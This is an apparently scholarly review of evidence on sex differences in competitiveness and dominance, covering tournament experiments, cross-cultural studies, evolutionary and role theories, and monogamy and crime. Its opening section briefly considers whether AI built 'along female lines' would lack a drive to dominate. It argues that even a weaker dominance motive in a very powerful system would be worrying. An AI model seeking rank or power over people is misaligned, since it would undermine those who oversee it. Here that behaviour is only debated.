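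The study is good evidence against the idea that giving power to women reliably brings peace. It is much weaker evidence that women want power, because these queens inherited it. Catherine II of Russia is a better example of a woman who sought power, since she had no hereditary claim to the throne and took it from her husband in a coup in 1762.

### AI along female lines

Pinker supposed that AI developed along female lines would not want to kill innocents or to rule. Homicide figures support him on violence between adults. But Clutton-Brock and Huchard think that in social species females probably kill infants more often than males do. We can't infer how often women kill from species such as meerkats, but the animal evidence does show that being female does not in general prevent the killing of innocents.

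Females in many species fight for rank, defend it for years and pass it on to their daughters, so the evidence does not suggest that females lack dominance motives. Women's motives are harder to observe. Women may want rank less than men on average, and researchers have tried to settle this question with tournament experiments. Pinker's remark was partly a joke at the expense of male technologists, and he may have meant only that women are less inclined to conquer. But a weaker desire for dominance would be much less reassuring than none, especially in a system with far more power than any woman has had.

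Contests between females are usually less lethal than contests between males, and they still serve reproduction, whereas AIs do not reproduce. A defender of Pinker could cite both facts in reply. But the lower lethality concerns how females compete, not whether they want to win. Everything that natural selection has favoured serves reproduction, including hunger and the fear of heights. Relying on this point also gives up the contrast between the sexes, since selection would then have given both a reason to seek rank. That leaves the broader argument Pinker made in 2019, that dominance comes from competition of any kind.

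## Sex differences in competitiveness and the theories that explain them

Women might want rank less than men do on average, even though females in many species fight for it. Psychologists and economists have compared the sexes on several measures, ranging from attitudes toward hierarchy to choices involving real money. Men usually score higher, but the size of the gap varies a lot. One theory attributes the gap to ancestral men competing for mates, while the main rival theory attributes it to the different work that men and women do.

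### How much the sexes overlap

*Social dominance orientation* is a questionnaire score for how far a person supports hierarchy between groups, such as races or classes, and someone who scores high may not want to lead anything. Other questionnaires measure how much people value power, which covers wealth and authority over others, or how assertive they are (how readily they speak up and take charge). Psychologists also put people in a group with no appointed leader and record who takes the lead, which depends on how the others react as well as on ambition. None of these measures isolates a dominance drive, because people can want authority or money as a means to other things.

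Researchers usually report sex differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the male and female averages in standard deviations. Schwartz and Rubel (2005) compared the values of 77,528 people in 70 countries. Men valued power more than women did, with a *d* of 0.32. This was the largest sex difference among the ten values they studied, but differences between cultures were much larger.

If scores follow bell curves with the same spread in both sexes, *d* determines how much the curves overlap. The curves cross halfway between the two averages, which for a *d* of 0.32 is 0.16 standard deviations above the women's average and 0.16 below the men's. At that point, 43.6% of women score higher and 43.6% of men score lower, and these shares add up to an overlap of 87%. In general, the overlap is 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The chance that a randomly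 chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman is Φ(*d*/√2), or 59% here.

Men score higher than women on social dominance orientation in most samples, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Feingold's 1994 review found that men also scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher on assertiveness questionnaires, but a 2007 review by Leaper and Ayres found a gap of only about 0.1 when researchers recorded how assertively adults spoke. In 1991, Eagly and Karau combined studies of groups without appointed leaders and found that men were more likely to emerge as leader, with a gap of 0.32. This gap was larger in groups that met only briefly. Women were slightly more likely than men to emerge as the person who kept relations smooth.

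| Measure | *d* | Overlap | Chance that a man outscores a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value placed on power | 0.32 | 87% | 59% |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.2 to 0.5 | 80% to 92% | 56% to 64% |
| Assertiveness, questionnaires | 0.5 | 80% | 64% |
| Assertiveness, recorded speech | 0.1 | 96% | 53% |
| Emergence as leader | 0.32 | 87% | 59% |

Sex accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in how much people value power (*d* = 0.32). A theory that fully explained the sex difference would therefore leave nearly all the variation unexplained, and would not explain why women value power at all.

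### Niederle and Vesterlund's tournament

Economists prefer to measure competitiveness by choices that affect what people earn. In *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?*, Niederle and Vesterlund (2007) had 40 men and 40 women add up sets of five two-digit numbers in five-minute rounds. In the first round, each correct answer earned 50 cents. In the second, they competed in groups of two men and two women, and the best in each group earned $2 per correct answer while the other three earned nothing. Before the third round, participants chose between the two payment schemes. Anyone who chose the tournament had to beat the other group members' second-round scores, so winning took no money from anyone else.

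Men and women performed about equally well, yet 73% of the men and 35% of the women chose the tournament, so differences in ability cannot explain the gap. The tournament paid four times as much per answer, which meant that entering raised expected earnings for anyone with more than a 25% chance of winning, the average chance in a group of four. Many high-performing women who stayed out earned less than they could have, as did many low-performing men who entered.

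Confidence explains part of the gap in tournament entry. Three quarters of the men and 43% of the women guessed that they had come first in their group, when only one person in four could have. But even among people who thought they had come first, 80% of men entered the tournament and only 50% of women did. Participants could also submit their first-round score to a tournament without doing any more sums, which involved a similar risk but didn't require them to compete again. Adjusting for guessed rank reduced the 38-point gap to about 28 points, and adjusting for this choice too reduced it to about 16. *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?* attributes the remainder to a difference in how much men and women like competing.

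Part of that remainder may come from measurement error. Guessed rank is a crude measure of confidence, so adjusting for it removes too little of the gap. Suppose confidence explained all 38 points, but 40% of the variation in measured confidence within each sex was noise. The adjustment would then remove only 60% of the gap and leave about 15 points that looked like a taste for competition. In 2019 Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv measured confidence and attitudes to risk more thoroughly in a larger sample, and the remaining gap disappeared. Van Veldhuizen later offered people a gamble with the same odds but no opponent, and the gap between men and women was almost the same.

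Buser (2026), in *Gender differences in willingness to compete*, reviews this dispute and concludes that competitiveness is a separate trait, but is less certain whether men have more of it. Women rate themselves as less competitive on questionnaires. In a Dutch survey that separated enjoyment of competition from the desire to win, the sexes differed most in enjoyment, while the desire to win was more closely associated with narcissism and a readiness to manipulate people. If the desire to win is closer to a dominance drive than enjoyment is, the tournament gap probably exaggerates the sex difference in that drive. However, women were also less willing than men to enter contests that allowed sabotage and lying, and people willing to enter them were more likely to hold management positions.

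Reaching high office usually involves losing some contests, so persistence may matter as much as willingness to enter. In the Dutch Mathematical Olympiad, narrowly missing the second round made girls less likely to take part again but had no effect on boys. Several studies have found the same pattern in elections, but a study of local and state elections in the United States found men and women equally persistent. Competitiveness also explains little of who gets to the top. In Dutch survey data, adjusting for it reduced the gap in high-level positions between equally educated men and women by about 10%.

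### Tasks and settings that shrink the gap

Later studies have mostly found a smaller difference than the first one did. Markowsky and Beblo (2022), in *When do we observe a gender gap in competition entry?*, combined 409 estimates from 110 studies and found that men entered tournaments 13 percentage points more often than women. In a representative Dutch sample, 34% of working-age men and 22% of working-age women entered. If willingness to compete follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, those rates imply a *d* of about 0.36 and an 86% overlap between the two curves. The first study's rates of 73% and 35% imply a *d* of 1.0 and a 62% overlap.

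The sex gap in willingness to compete depends partly on the task. *Competing Against Stereotypes* (Hild and Hilweg-Waldeck, 2026) covers 127 papers that used 30 tasks. Men entered competitions more often than women in most tasks, especially forecasting share prices and throwing balls into a bucket. Women entered more often when the task was recognising emotions or remembering pictures. Differences in performance between men and women explained only 1.7% of the variation in the gap across tasks, while beliefs about which sex performs better explained 54%.

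Hild and Hilweg-Waldeck then tried to change those beliefs by describing the same task as either a maths or a memory task. Under the maths label, the share of participants who thought men did better rose by 12 percentage points, but entry did not change. This is only weak evidence against a causal role for stereotypes, because the expected effect was small. Men entered 18 points more often than women among participants who thought men did better, and equally often among those who thought women did better. Even if beliefs caused that whole difference, moving 12% of participants from one belief to the other would change the overall gap by only about two points, which is very hard to detect. A second experiment with stronger cues also changed beliefs without changing entry. Competitiveness may also cause the belief that men do better, since men who like competing may want to think so.

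Women's reluctance to compete also depends on whom they compete against and who benefits. Two studies found no sex difference when people competed against their own earlier scores, although a third found that the gap returned when earnings varied more. In one experiment, competing in teams reduced the gap by two thirds, partly because fewer men entered. Women entered as often as men when all their opponents were women, and they were more willing to compete when the prize went to their children. Beating strangers for a personal prize therefore seems to appeal to fewer women, but women do not seem to dislike competition as such.

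### Maasai, Khasi and later comparisons

If the gap depends on upbringing and women's position in society, it should shrink or reverse where women have more control. *Gender Differences in Competition* (Gneezy, Leonard and List, 2009) tested this among the Maasai of Tanzania, who trace descent and pass on property through men, and the Khasi of north-east India, who do so through women. Among the Khasi, the youngest daughter usually inherits the family house, and her husband often moves in with her family. Although the Khasi are matrilineal, men have traditionally run their village councils.

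Gneezy and colleagues gave each participant ten throws of a tennis ball at a bucket three metres away. An unseen opponent did the same elsewhere. Participants could take a fixed sum for each successful throw or three times as much if they beat the opponent.

| Society | Men who chose to compete | Women who chose to compete |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 20 of 40 (50%) | 9 of 34 (26%) |
| Khasi | 11 of 28 (39%) | 28 of 52 (54%) |

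The reversal among the Khasi made the study famous, but it is the least certain part of the result. Khasi women led by about 15 percentage points, but with only 28 men in the sample, a standard test gives a range from 8 points behind to 37 points ahead. The difference between the two societies is better supported. Men led among the Maasai, and the two opposite gaps add up to 38 points, with a 95% range of about 7 to 69.

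Societies that differ in descent also differ in many other ways, so later researchers compared neighbouring groups. In 2013 Andersen and colleagues compared a matrilineal and a patriarchal society in India. Girls became less competitive than boys around puberty in the patriarchal society, but the sexes did not differ at any age in the matrilineal one. In 2021 Lowes compared matrilineal and patrilineal groups from the same part of Central Africa and found a sex gap in competitiveness of similar size in both. Matrilineal descent is therefore not enough by itself to remove the gap.

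China provides better evidence that institutions matter. Buser describes a 2019 study by Booth and colleagues in which women who grew up in Beijing under the communist regime were more inclined to compete than younger Beijing women raised in the market period. The older women were also more competitive than women in Taipei. Genes are unlikely to explain these differences, because most people in the two cities share recent ancestry and two generations are too few for much evolution.

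In the widest comparison of general populations, which used questionnaires from 62 countries, men described themselves as more competitive than women in every country except China. An average difference this widespread could reflect evolved dispositions, but it could also arise because women bear children and, nearly everywhere, do most of the childcare.

### Two theories and their predictions

The evolutionary account starts from competition for mates. If winning contests and gaining status brought men more extra children than they brought women, selection should have made men more willing to compete. Campbell adds that mothers lost more by taking risks. In *Does sexual selection explain human sex differences in aggression?*, Archer (2009) argues that sexual selection explains the evidence on aggression better than its main rival, the biosocial role theory of the psychologists Alice Eagly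 and Wendy Wood.

Biosocial role theory also starts with physical sex differences. In *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of the Behavior of Women and Men* (2002), Wood and Eagly argue that men's size and strength and women's pregnancies and nursing made some work easier for one sex than for the other. The exact division of work depended on the local economy and technology. Where men did the work that brought wealth and authority, people came to expect men to be assertive and women to be caring. Children learn these expectations, and adults who defy them may face social penalties. The theory also holds that hormones change when people compete or become parents, which helps fit them to their roles.

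Both theories accept that biology matters, but they disagree about whether selection directly shaped men's and women's motives. Wood and Eagly doubt that sexual selection was important, partly because men and women differ less in body size and canine teeth than males and females of many other primates. Archer replies that male strength is evidence of past contests between men. If selection equipped men to fight, it probably also changed their willingness to fight. This argument is reasonable for fighting but weaker for competitiveness in general, because greater strength does not make it more rewarding to compete against a rival at adding numbers.

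The table gives each theory's most natural predictions, including some that go beyond Archer's own comparison.

| Evidence | Sexual selection | Biosocial role theory |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Gap may appear early; risky competition peaks in young adults | Gap starts small and grows as children learn their roles |
| Androgens before birth | Girls with more exposure compete more | Little direct effect |
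| Division of labour | Gap survives where the sexes do similar work | Gap shrinks where the sexes do similar work |
| Change over time | Average gap changes slowly | Gap narrows as women take on new roles |
| Shortage of men | Women compete more for mates | No change unless roles change too |

Several well-known findings don't help to choose between the theories, because both predict them. Both predict a larger sex difference in physical aggression than in verbal aggression, and neither predicts that men are angrier. Women's greater willingness to compete for their children's benefit also fits both, since it could have evolved or could come from the role of mother.

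### Toddlers and hormones before birth

Archer's best evidence against a pure learning account is that boys are more aggressive than girls from an early age. Mothers in one large study reported more physical aggression in boys than in girls at 17 months, and the gap was no larger at 29 months. If children learned the difference gradually from the people around them, the gap should have grown. In another long-running study, physical aggression peaked between the ages of two and three and then declined, which suggests that children mostly learn to restrain it.

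The result tests role theory more severely than sexual selection. Archer concedes that sexual selection does not predict the age at which a difference should appear, so a gap that opened only at puberty would also have fitted his theory. He also had to work out role theory's prediction himself, because its proponents had said little about timing. Behme's commentary *Does sexual selection explain why human aggression peaks in early childhood?* (2009) argues that the same evidence could mean that selection favoured the ability to curb aggression. If so, a mother's need to stay alive might explain why girls curb it sooner better than men's contests over mates would.

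Competitiveness may also develop differently from aggression. In one study of children aged 9 to 12, boys were more willing than girls to enter tournaments in Sweden but not in Colombia. Another study found no sex difference among Armenian children. If a single inborn disposition caused both toddlers' pushing and adults' tournament entry, the sex difference in tournament entry should be more consistent among children.

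Congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited disorder, allows a more direct test of the effects of early hormones, because it makes the adrenal glands produce unusually large amounts of androgens before birth. Affected girls are usually treated with hormones and raised as girls, and on average they prefer boys' toys more than their unaffected sisters do. In a 2007 study by Pasterski and colleagues, mothers also reported that affected girls aged 3 to 11 were more aggressive and active than their sisters. This result is harder to explain with role theory, because the sisters grow up in the same family.

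The comparison is still imperfect because some affected girls are born with partly masculine genitals, so their parents may treat them differently, and the illness and its treatment could also affect behaviour. There is also much less evidence about whether these girls grow up to want more power. In the small Australian study of people without the condition, hormones in cord blood did not predict willingness to compete. A larger literature on indirect signs of hormone exposure before birth, such as left-handedness, has produced null or contradictory results. The evidence therefore supports an early hormonal influence on play and probably on aggression, but not yet on the pursuit of rank.

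### Ploughs and changing roles

The best evidence that work shapes beliefs about the sexes comes from farming. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that plough farming had lowered women's standing. A plough takes more upper-body strength than a hoe and is hard to use while looking after small children. Where people used ploughs, men therefore did most of the fieldwork and women worked more in and around the home.

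In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested whether traditional farming methods still influence gender roles by matching anthropological records of how ethnic groups farmed with information about their descendants. Where ancestors had used the plough, fewer women now had paid jobs, owned firms or sat in parliament, and people were more likely to think that men had a greater right to scarce jobs. The pattern also appeared among children of immigrants in the United States and Europe, who lived under the same laws and in the same economies as their neighbours. Alesina and colleagues therefore think that parents kept passing on beliefs about gender roles after the farming that shaped them had ended.

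Societies that already gave women less freedom might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To check this, Alesina and colleagues used soil and climate to predict where the plough would be adopted. Wheat and barley benefit more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, so land suited to wheat made adoption more likely for reasons unrelated to earlier attitudes. The results held, though such land could also have affected women's position in other ways, for example by making some farmers rich.

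This fits biosocial role theory closely, because the argument is that strength and childcare shaped the division of labour, which in turn shaped expectations. But Alesina and colleagues measured jobs and attitudes, not how much women wanted rank. A highly ambitious woman may stay out of politics because voters will not support her or her family objects. The finding is also compatible with sexual selection, which could have produced the difference in strength that made ploughing men's work.

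Changes over time are better evidence about motives. In 2001 Twenge compared the assertiveness scores of American women in studies published between 1931 and 1993. The scores rose until the end of the Second World War, fell over the next two decades and then rose again, following the same pattern as women's education and place in the workforce. Men's scores showed no clear overall trend. Badura and colleagues found in 2018 that the gap between how often men and women emerge as leaders had also narrowed over the decades. These changes are far too fast for evolution to explain, and women's scores rose and fell with their roles, as Eagly and Wood would predict. Some women may only have felt freer to describe themselves as assertive, but that would not explain why groups more often accepted women as leaders.

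Extreme social roles can greatly change behaviour. In the nineteenth century, the West African kingdom of Dahomey maintained an army of several thousand women, and French soldiers who fought them reported their ferocity. The kingdom trained these women to fight and usually forbade them to have children, so they lacked the two features of women's lives that Wood and Eagly emphasise most. They were also a selected minority. Their example shows that many women can become formidable fighters, but not whether an average woman would take to fighting as readily as an average man.

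### The gender-equality dispute

Surveys often find a larger gap in countries where men and women are more equal, although it should be smaller there if unequal roles cause it. Two teams used data from the Programme for International Student Assessment to compare high-school students across 79 countries. Boys described themselves as more competitive than girls in most countries, and the gap was wider in the more equal ones. Markowsky and Beblo found signs of the same pattern in tournament experiments. The survey of 62 countries found neither a larger nor a smaller gap where women were more equal.

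In 2009 Schwartz and Rubel-Lifschitz reported that the gap between men and women in how much they value power was also larger in more equal countries, although both sexes valued it less there. They suggested that equality and security allow men and women to pursue what they already care about. This explanation is compatible with evolutionary theory, but sexual selection predicts the larger gap only if we also assume that poverty or tradition normally hides inborn differences.

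Critics have questioned both the data and the explanation. People may judge themselves against others of their own sex, particularly where men and women lead separate lives. An average woman and an average man would then both describe themselves as moderately competitive, and the questionnaire would show no gap even if the man competed far more. Careless or confused answers also shrink the measured gap. If 81% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people in one country and 36% does in another, a true *d* of 0.5 would be measured as 0.45 in the first and 0.30 in the second. More equal countries also tend to be richer, and their students may be more used to such questionnaires.

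Tournament experiments don't rely on people describing themselves, but most countries have only a few, often with different tasks. Comparing the children of immigrants could help, because they grow up under the same institutions. A Norwegian study found a smaller gap among people whose parents came from more equal countries, which supports role theory. In the international student data, however, girls whose parents came from more equal countries were less competitive, and nobody has yet explained why the two results disagree.

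The dispute also depends on what equality means. Eagly and Wood found in 1999 that men and women differed more in what they wanted from a partner where gender roles were more traditional, which is the opposite of the pattern for competitiveness. A national index would rate a country with many women in parliament as equal even if it still had strong stereotypes about girls and mathematics. The competitiveness results are a serious problem for the simple claim that legal and economic equality will close the gap. They are less of a problem for a version of role theory in which stereotypes outlast the division of labour, as the plough study suggests they do, but that version is harder to refute.

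### What would separate the theories

The commentaries on Archer's paper show that the two sides agree little on what counts as a test, and each side's theory can explain most results after the event. Pound, Daly and Wilson (2009), in *There's no contest*, argue that sexual selection explains sex differences in aggression and violence better than social constructionist theories do. Eagly and Wood (2009), in *Sexual selection does not provide an adequate theory of sex differences*, reply that their own theory can account for the phenomena Archer describes. In their theory, the differences arise flexibly as social and ecological conditions interact with men's and women's bodies.

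Bailey, Oxford and Geary (2009), in *Ultimate and proximate influences on human sex differences*, favour sexual selection as an explanation but point out that social learning does not contradict it. Selection could have made boys more interested in rough contests, and adults could then have trained them to be fiercer. Studies can therefore find effects of upbringing without refuting an evolved difference, or effects of hormones without showing that upbringing is unimportant. The theories disagree only about what sex difference would remain if boys and girls had the same experiences and prospects.

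No society provides those conditions, but two kinds of evidence would come closer than existing evidence does. One would be a large study that measured hormone levels in the womb early in pregnancy, in ordinary families who never learn the results. If girls with higher levels were later more willing to compete for rank, their parents' response to a diagnosis could not explain it. A clear null result would count against an effect of those hormones, though selection could have worked through other mechanisms.

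The other test would compare places that differ in their ratio of men to women but not in the work each sex does. Sexual selection predicts that men will compete harder where women are scarce, and women where men are scarce. Role theory predicts no such change as long as work and expectations stay the same. Wars have often left too few men, but they have also moved women into men's jobs, so both theories would predict more competitive women afterwards. Researchers would have to compare women in similar jobs and measure competition for rank at work as well as for partners. If a shortage of men made women compete harder for husbands but not for promotion, sexual selection would explain their rivalry over mates but not their ambition at work.

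## Monogamous marriage and competition among men

Marriage rules change what a man gains by outranking others. Where polygyny is allowed, a successful man can have several wives at once. Normative monogamy is a law or custom that limits each person to one spouse at a time. If men seek rank partly because it wins them wives, monogamy should make them less competitive.

### Why rich men accept one wife

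Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012), in *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, argue that monogamy reduces competition among men and that it spread for this reason. Some monogamous societies are small groups in harsh places, where no man is rich enough to attract a second wife. Others are among the largest and most successful ancient states, which is puzzling because the rich men who would have gained most from polygyny usually had the most say over the law.

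One proposed explanation for the spread of monogamous marriage is cultural group selection, in which societies compete through war, trade or prestige, and the customs of the successful ones spread. Under polygyny, high-ranking men marry women whom poorer men would otherwise have married. Wilson and Daly argued that men with no hope of a wife have little to lose, so more of them rob, fight and gamble. On this account, a monogamous society has fewer such men, and its rich men put their money into businesses and children because they cannot spend it on more wives. The society therefore prospers, and its neighbours either adopt its marriage customs or lose to it.

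Henrich and colleagues limit this claim to large states with commerce and standing armies. They think polygyny may be the better custom for groups that live by raiding, because it gives many young men a reason to raid. Among the Kuria of Tanzania, a sister's marriage brings her family cattle, and young men without sisters are much more likely to steal the cattle they need to marry.

For nineteenth-century Mormons, the opportunity for selection was 2.4 times as large among men as among women in 1830, but only 1.17 times as large late in the century, after the United States government had suppressed polygyny. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that much else changed on the frontier in those decades. Ross and colleagues studied a much larger sample of societies and did not find significantly lower reproductive skew among men under monogamy.

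There is less evidence that monogamy makes men invest more in their children. In records of 90 Mormon households, poor men averaged 1.4 wives and 6.9 children surviving to age 15 per wife, while rich men averaged 3.2 wives and 5.5 surviving children per wife. Even rich men with only one or two wives had fewer surviving children per wife than poor men did, and Henrich and colleagues suspect that these men spent their resources seeking more wives. But the figures also depend on how many children each wife bore, so they do not show that rich fathers neglected their children.

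### How many men polygyny leaves single

If 100 men and 100 women all want to marry and ten of the men have three wives each, the other 90 men have only 70 women left to marry, so at least 20 men stay single. Henrich and colleagues use a more unequal example with 20 men and 20 women. Twelve men marry, five of them take a second wife, two of those five take a third, and one of those two takes a fourth. The other eight men, 40% of the total, have no one to marry.

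Both examples assume equal numbers of men and women. More generally, let *f* be the number of women available per man, *s* the share of men with several wives and *w* the average number of wives those men have. If every woman marries, the share of men who stay single is 1 − *f* + *s*(*w* − 1), or zero if that is negative. In the example of 100 men, *s* is 0.1 and *w* is 3, so 20% of men stay single when *f* is 1, and no man has to when *f* is 1.2 or more.

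Men usually marry women younger than themselves. This can raise *f* above 1 because younger age groups are larger in a growing population, and because women who marry young have had fewer years in which to die than the men they marry. The table adds these effects one at a time, with ten men in every hundred still having three wives each.

| Assumption added | Women per 100 men | Men left single |
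|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 100 | 20 |
| 105 boys born for every 100 girls | 95 | 25 |
| Wives ten years younger, population growing 2% a year | 116 | 4 |
| 70% of girls live to 20, 62% of boys live to 30 | 131 | 0 |

In the last row, 11 women are left over. Without population growth, about 12 men would still be single. In a shrinking population, a large age gap would reduce the number of women available.

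Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025), in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, used detailed mortality tables to calculate what share of men could have an average of 2.5 wives while every other man of the same age still found one. With no population growth, no age gap between spouses, and life expectancies of 45 for men and 50 for women, only 0.7% of men aged 25 could. With 2% growth, a ten-year age gap, and life expectancies of 30 for men and 38 for women, 52% of men aged 45 could. The conditions that allow more polygyny are broadly those of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, where polygyny is most common.

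However, a large age gap means that men wait longer to marry. If women marry at 20 and men at 30, every man who lives long enough may find a wife, but men are single throughout their twenties, when they are most likely to kill.

### What the censuses show

Gaddy and colleagues then compared districts within countries, using 84 million records from 74 censuses in 30 mostly African countries. If polygyny keeps men from marrying, districts with more polygynous husbands should have more never-married men in their twenties. These districts had significantly more such men in six censuses and significantly fewer in 34.

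They found a similar pattern in the 1880 census of the United States. In the 24 counties with Mormon polygyny, fewer men in their twenties were single than in other western counties, the Midwest or the Northeast, though more were than in the South. These figures do not support Henrich and colleagues' inference that, because the men in the 90 Mormon households had 183 wives between them, about 93 other men must have had none.

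Gaddy and colleagues suggest that places where polygyny is common also put strong pressure on everyone to marry, and that this pressure outweighs any shortage of women. They do not claim that polygyny itself helps men to marry. The pressure to marry could also hide a real shortage of women. In *Polygyny’s marriage squeeze is real but temporary*, the economist Jingyuan Deng (2026) reanalysed the international data using the number of wives per husband. This measure distinguishes a man with two wives from a man with five, and it includes wives who live in separate houses, whom census takers may not link to their husband. After pooling the censuses and adjusting for education, population density and the sex ratio, Deng found that more young men were single where husbands had more wives. The effect was largest at ages 20 to 24 and had almost vanished among men in their forties.

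In *Reply to Deng* (2026), Gaddy and colleagues object that adjusting for the sex ratio and education can distort the result, because polygyny may itself affect who migrates and who goes to school. They add that, without these adjustments, polygyny poorly predicts how many men are single, and so predicts conflict even less well.

The objection to the adjustments is reasonable, but Deng's age pattern is what we would expect if polygyny makes men marry later. The pattern also weakens the link to violence, because a man of 22 who can expect to marry at 28 has much to lose.

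### Does marriage make men less criminal?

Henrich and colleagues review two studies that followed the same men over time, which helps to separate any effect of marriage from the possibility that violent men are less likely to marry. Sampson and colleagues tracked former inmates of a Massachusetts reform school from age 17 to 70. A man was 35% less likely to commit a crime while he was married, and half as likely to commit a property or violent crime. Horney and colleagues studied inmates in Nebraska and found that men were about half as likely to offend while living with a wife, after allowing for work, school, and alcohol and drug use.

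Comparing a man with himself at different times rules out lasting differences between men, such as temperament, but not changes that come before a marriage. A man who has already broken with his old friends may find a wife more easily, and he might have offended less even if he had not married. In the Nebraska study, living with a girlfriend did not reduce crime, although it should have if men offended mainly because they lacked a mate. Marriage may bring obligations that living together does not, or the men who married may already have been settling down.

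Even if marriage causes the whole difference in crime between single and married men, its effect on a country's crime rate may be moderate. Suppose single men commit crimes at twice the rate of married men. If the share of men who are single rises from 10% to 30%, crime by men rises by only 18%. Henrich and colleagues expect a larger increase, because a shortage of wives should make men in general take more risks.

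To test this, Henrich and colleagues used figures that Kanazawa and Still had compiled for 157 countries, each scored from 0 to 3 for how common polygyny was among its cultures. Moving from the lowest score to the highest enlarged the pool of unmarried men by 13% to 27%. Countries with more unmarried men had more murder, rape, theft and fraud. Henrich and colleagues warn against relying much on these results, partly because the polygyny score is crude. Another problem is that they counted unmarried men from the age of 15, so young populations have more of them whatever the marriage system. Young populations may also have more crime for other reasons, but the controls they list do not include age structure.

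### Surplus men in China and elsewhere

China has a surplus of young men because parents who preferred sons aborted female fetuses. In *Sex Ratios and Crime* (2013), Edlund, Li and colleagues compared Chinese provinces from 1988 to 2004. Over that period the number of men per 100 women aged 16 to 25 rose from 102 to 106, and crime rose by 82%. The rise in crime cannot have caused the imbalance, which mostly arose around the time these people were born.

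Edlund and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in the sex ratio increased crime by 3.4%. The 4% rise over the period would then have increased crime by about 14%, a sixth or seventh of the total increase. The larger number of men could by itself account for at most 0.5 of the 3.4 percentage points, so men must also have become more likely to offend. Men married at about 25 on average, so many in this age group would have been single anyway. Edlund and colleagues therefore suspect that young men were responding to the prospect of having more trouble finding a wife.

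One model treats the search for a wife as a lottery in which men buy tickets by working, saving or taking risks, and each winner gets one wife. When there are equal numbers of men and women, men have no reason to buy tickets. The model implies that in a large population, the average man spends on tickets about 8% of what a wife is worth to him when there are 102 men per 100 women, and about 16% when there are 106. Average spending peaks at about 158 men per 100 women, then falls because the odds of winning become too poor.

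The 3.4% estimate is fragile. After adjusting for economic conditions and other age groups, Edlund and colleagues found a positive effect of the sex ratio on crime only when they also allowed each province its own trend over time. The results were also weaker when they used the sex ratio where people lived instead of where they were born, perhaps because more women than men leave poor areas.

The economist Lisa Cameron and her co-authors, in *China's Sex Ratio and Crime*, also conclude that pressure in the marriage market increases crime, specifically financially rewarding crime. This suggests that some men steal to afford marriage. But men can also save for it, and Wei and Zhang have argued that the shortage of women helps explain China's high savings rate.

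Studies disagree about whether a surplus of men increases violence. *Too many men* (Schacht, Rauch and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2014) reviewed 20 studies of sex ratios and violence. Nine found more violence where there were more men, including all those from India and China. Nine found less, one was mixed and one found no link. In one Indian study, districts with 97 men per 100 women had about half the murder rate of districts with 112. Every study that compared murder or assault across countries found less violence where there were more men.

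Reverse causation could explain part of that contrast. War, murder and prison all remove men, so a violent place may be short of men because it is violent. Countries also differ in far more ways than districts of India do. But a surplus of men might itself reduce violence. Kokko and Jennions argue that scarce mates are worth keeping, and Schacht and colleagues apply this argument to people. When men are scarce, they can desert one woman for another. In Schacht and colleagues' comparison of 15 small-scale populations, inequality among men tended to be greater where women outnumbered men, though the sample was too small to rule out the opposite.

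The effect of a surplus of men may also depend on the kind of violence. Some studies found less rape where men were plentiful, while others found more violence against wives and girlfriends, perhaps because men guarded partners they could not easily replace. Diamond-Smith and Rudolph (2018), in *The association between uneven sex ratios and violence*, used men's own reports from six Asian countries and found more rape and more partner violence where men outnumbered women.

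### Land and heirs

Monogamy may have arisen because farmland was scarce, rather than because of any effect on crime. When land is scarce, a man who divides it among many heirs may leave all of them poor. Suppose a man with 60 hectares has four children with each wife. A child who inherits at least ten hectares raises four children, while one who inherits less raises only one. With one wife, the man leaves 15 hectares to each of four heirs and has 16 grandchildren. With three wives, he leaves five hectares to each of twelve heirs and has 12 grandchildren. On this account, a rich man may accept monogamy because it benefits his family.

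Šaffa and colleagues compared the two explanations in nearly 200 societies, using methods that account for customs related societies inherited from common ancestors. According to the University of South Bohemia's *Monogamy evolved because of competition over inherited wealth, not to stabilize societies* (2026), monogamy was closely associated with private ownership of farmland and conditions that make land scarce. The evidence that it reduced violence or increased cooperation was weak and inconsistent. Pavel Duda, who led the study, says in *Monogamy arose due to inheritance, not due to social stability* that monogamy appeared repeatedly outside the Indo-European world, so the theory does not depend on Greece and Rome.

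Monogamy can also be common where no law requires it. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* (2018) used data from 29 populations to explain why polygyny became rarer in unequal farming societies. Most men were too poor to attract a second wife, and the few very rich men gained less from each additional one. Bauch and McElreath (2016), in *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy*, suggest infection as another cause of monogamy. In their simulations, sexually transmitted diseases persisted in large groups and reduced fertility, which favoured groups that punished polygyny.

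These explanations can be combined, since monogamy could have arisen to protect estates and then spread because it also reduced crime. However, its later spread is poor evidence that reducing crime was the reason. Japan banned polygyny in 1880 while it was copying Western armies, schools and factories, and its government may have copied monogamy too without knowing which Western practices had made the West strong.

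The inheritance theory also makes it less clear that monogamy allowed more men to marry. Families that want to keep an estate whole may prefer that some children not marry. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (2026) found that lifelong religious celibacy was also linked to competition over inherited wealth, in both Buddhist and Christian societies. Henrich and colleagues themselves mention that many adults in nineteenth-century Europe never married.

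### Ambition under monogamy

If Henrich and colleagues are right, at least some male rivalry responds to men's chances of marrying, which would support the claim that competition for mates shaped the human dominance drive. Institutions would then affect the form that rivalry takes. Schacht and colleagues describe Yanomamö men of Venezuela who raid other villages for wives, Kipsigis men who accumulate wealth to attract them, and Makushi men of Guyana who work for a bride's family. All of them compete for wives, but the men who work for a bride's family are not trying to dominate anyone by doing so.

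Many men in monogamous societies have sought power. Rome allowed a man only one wife at a time, and it conquered the lands around the Mediterranean. Julius Caesar was married to his third wife when he invaded Gaul, and the war brought him money to pay his debts, a loyal army and years of protection from prosecution. Spain, France and Britain built overseas empires under monogamy. Andrew Carnegie made one of the largest fortunes in history, but he married at 51 and had only one child.

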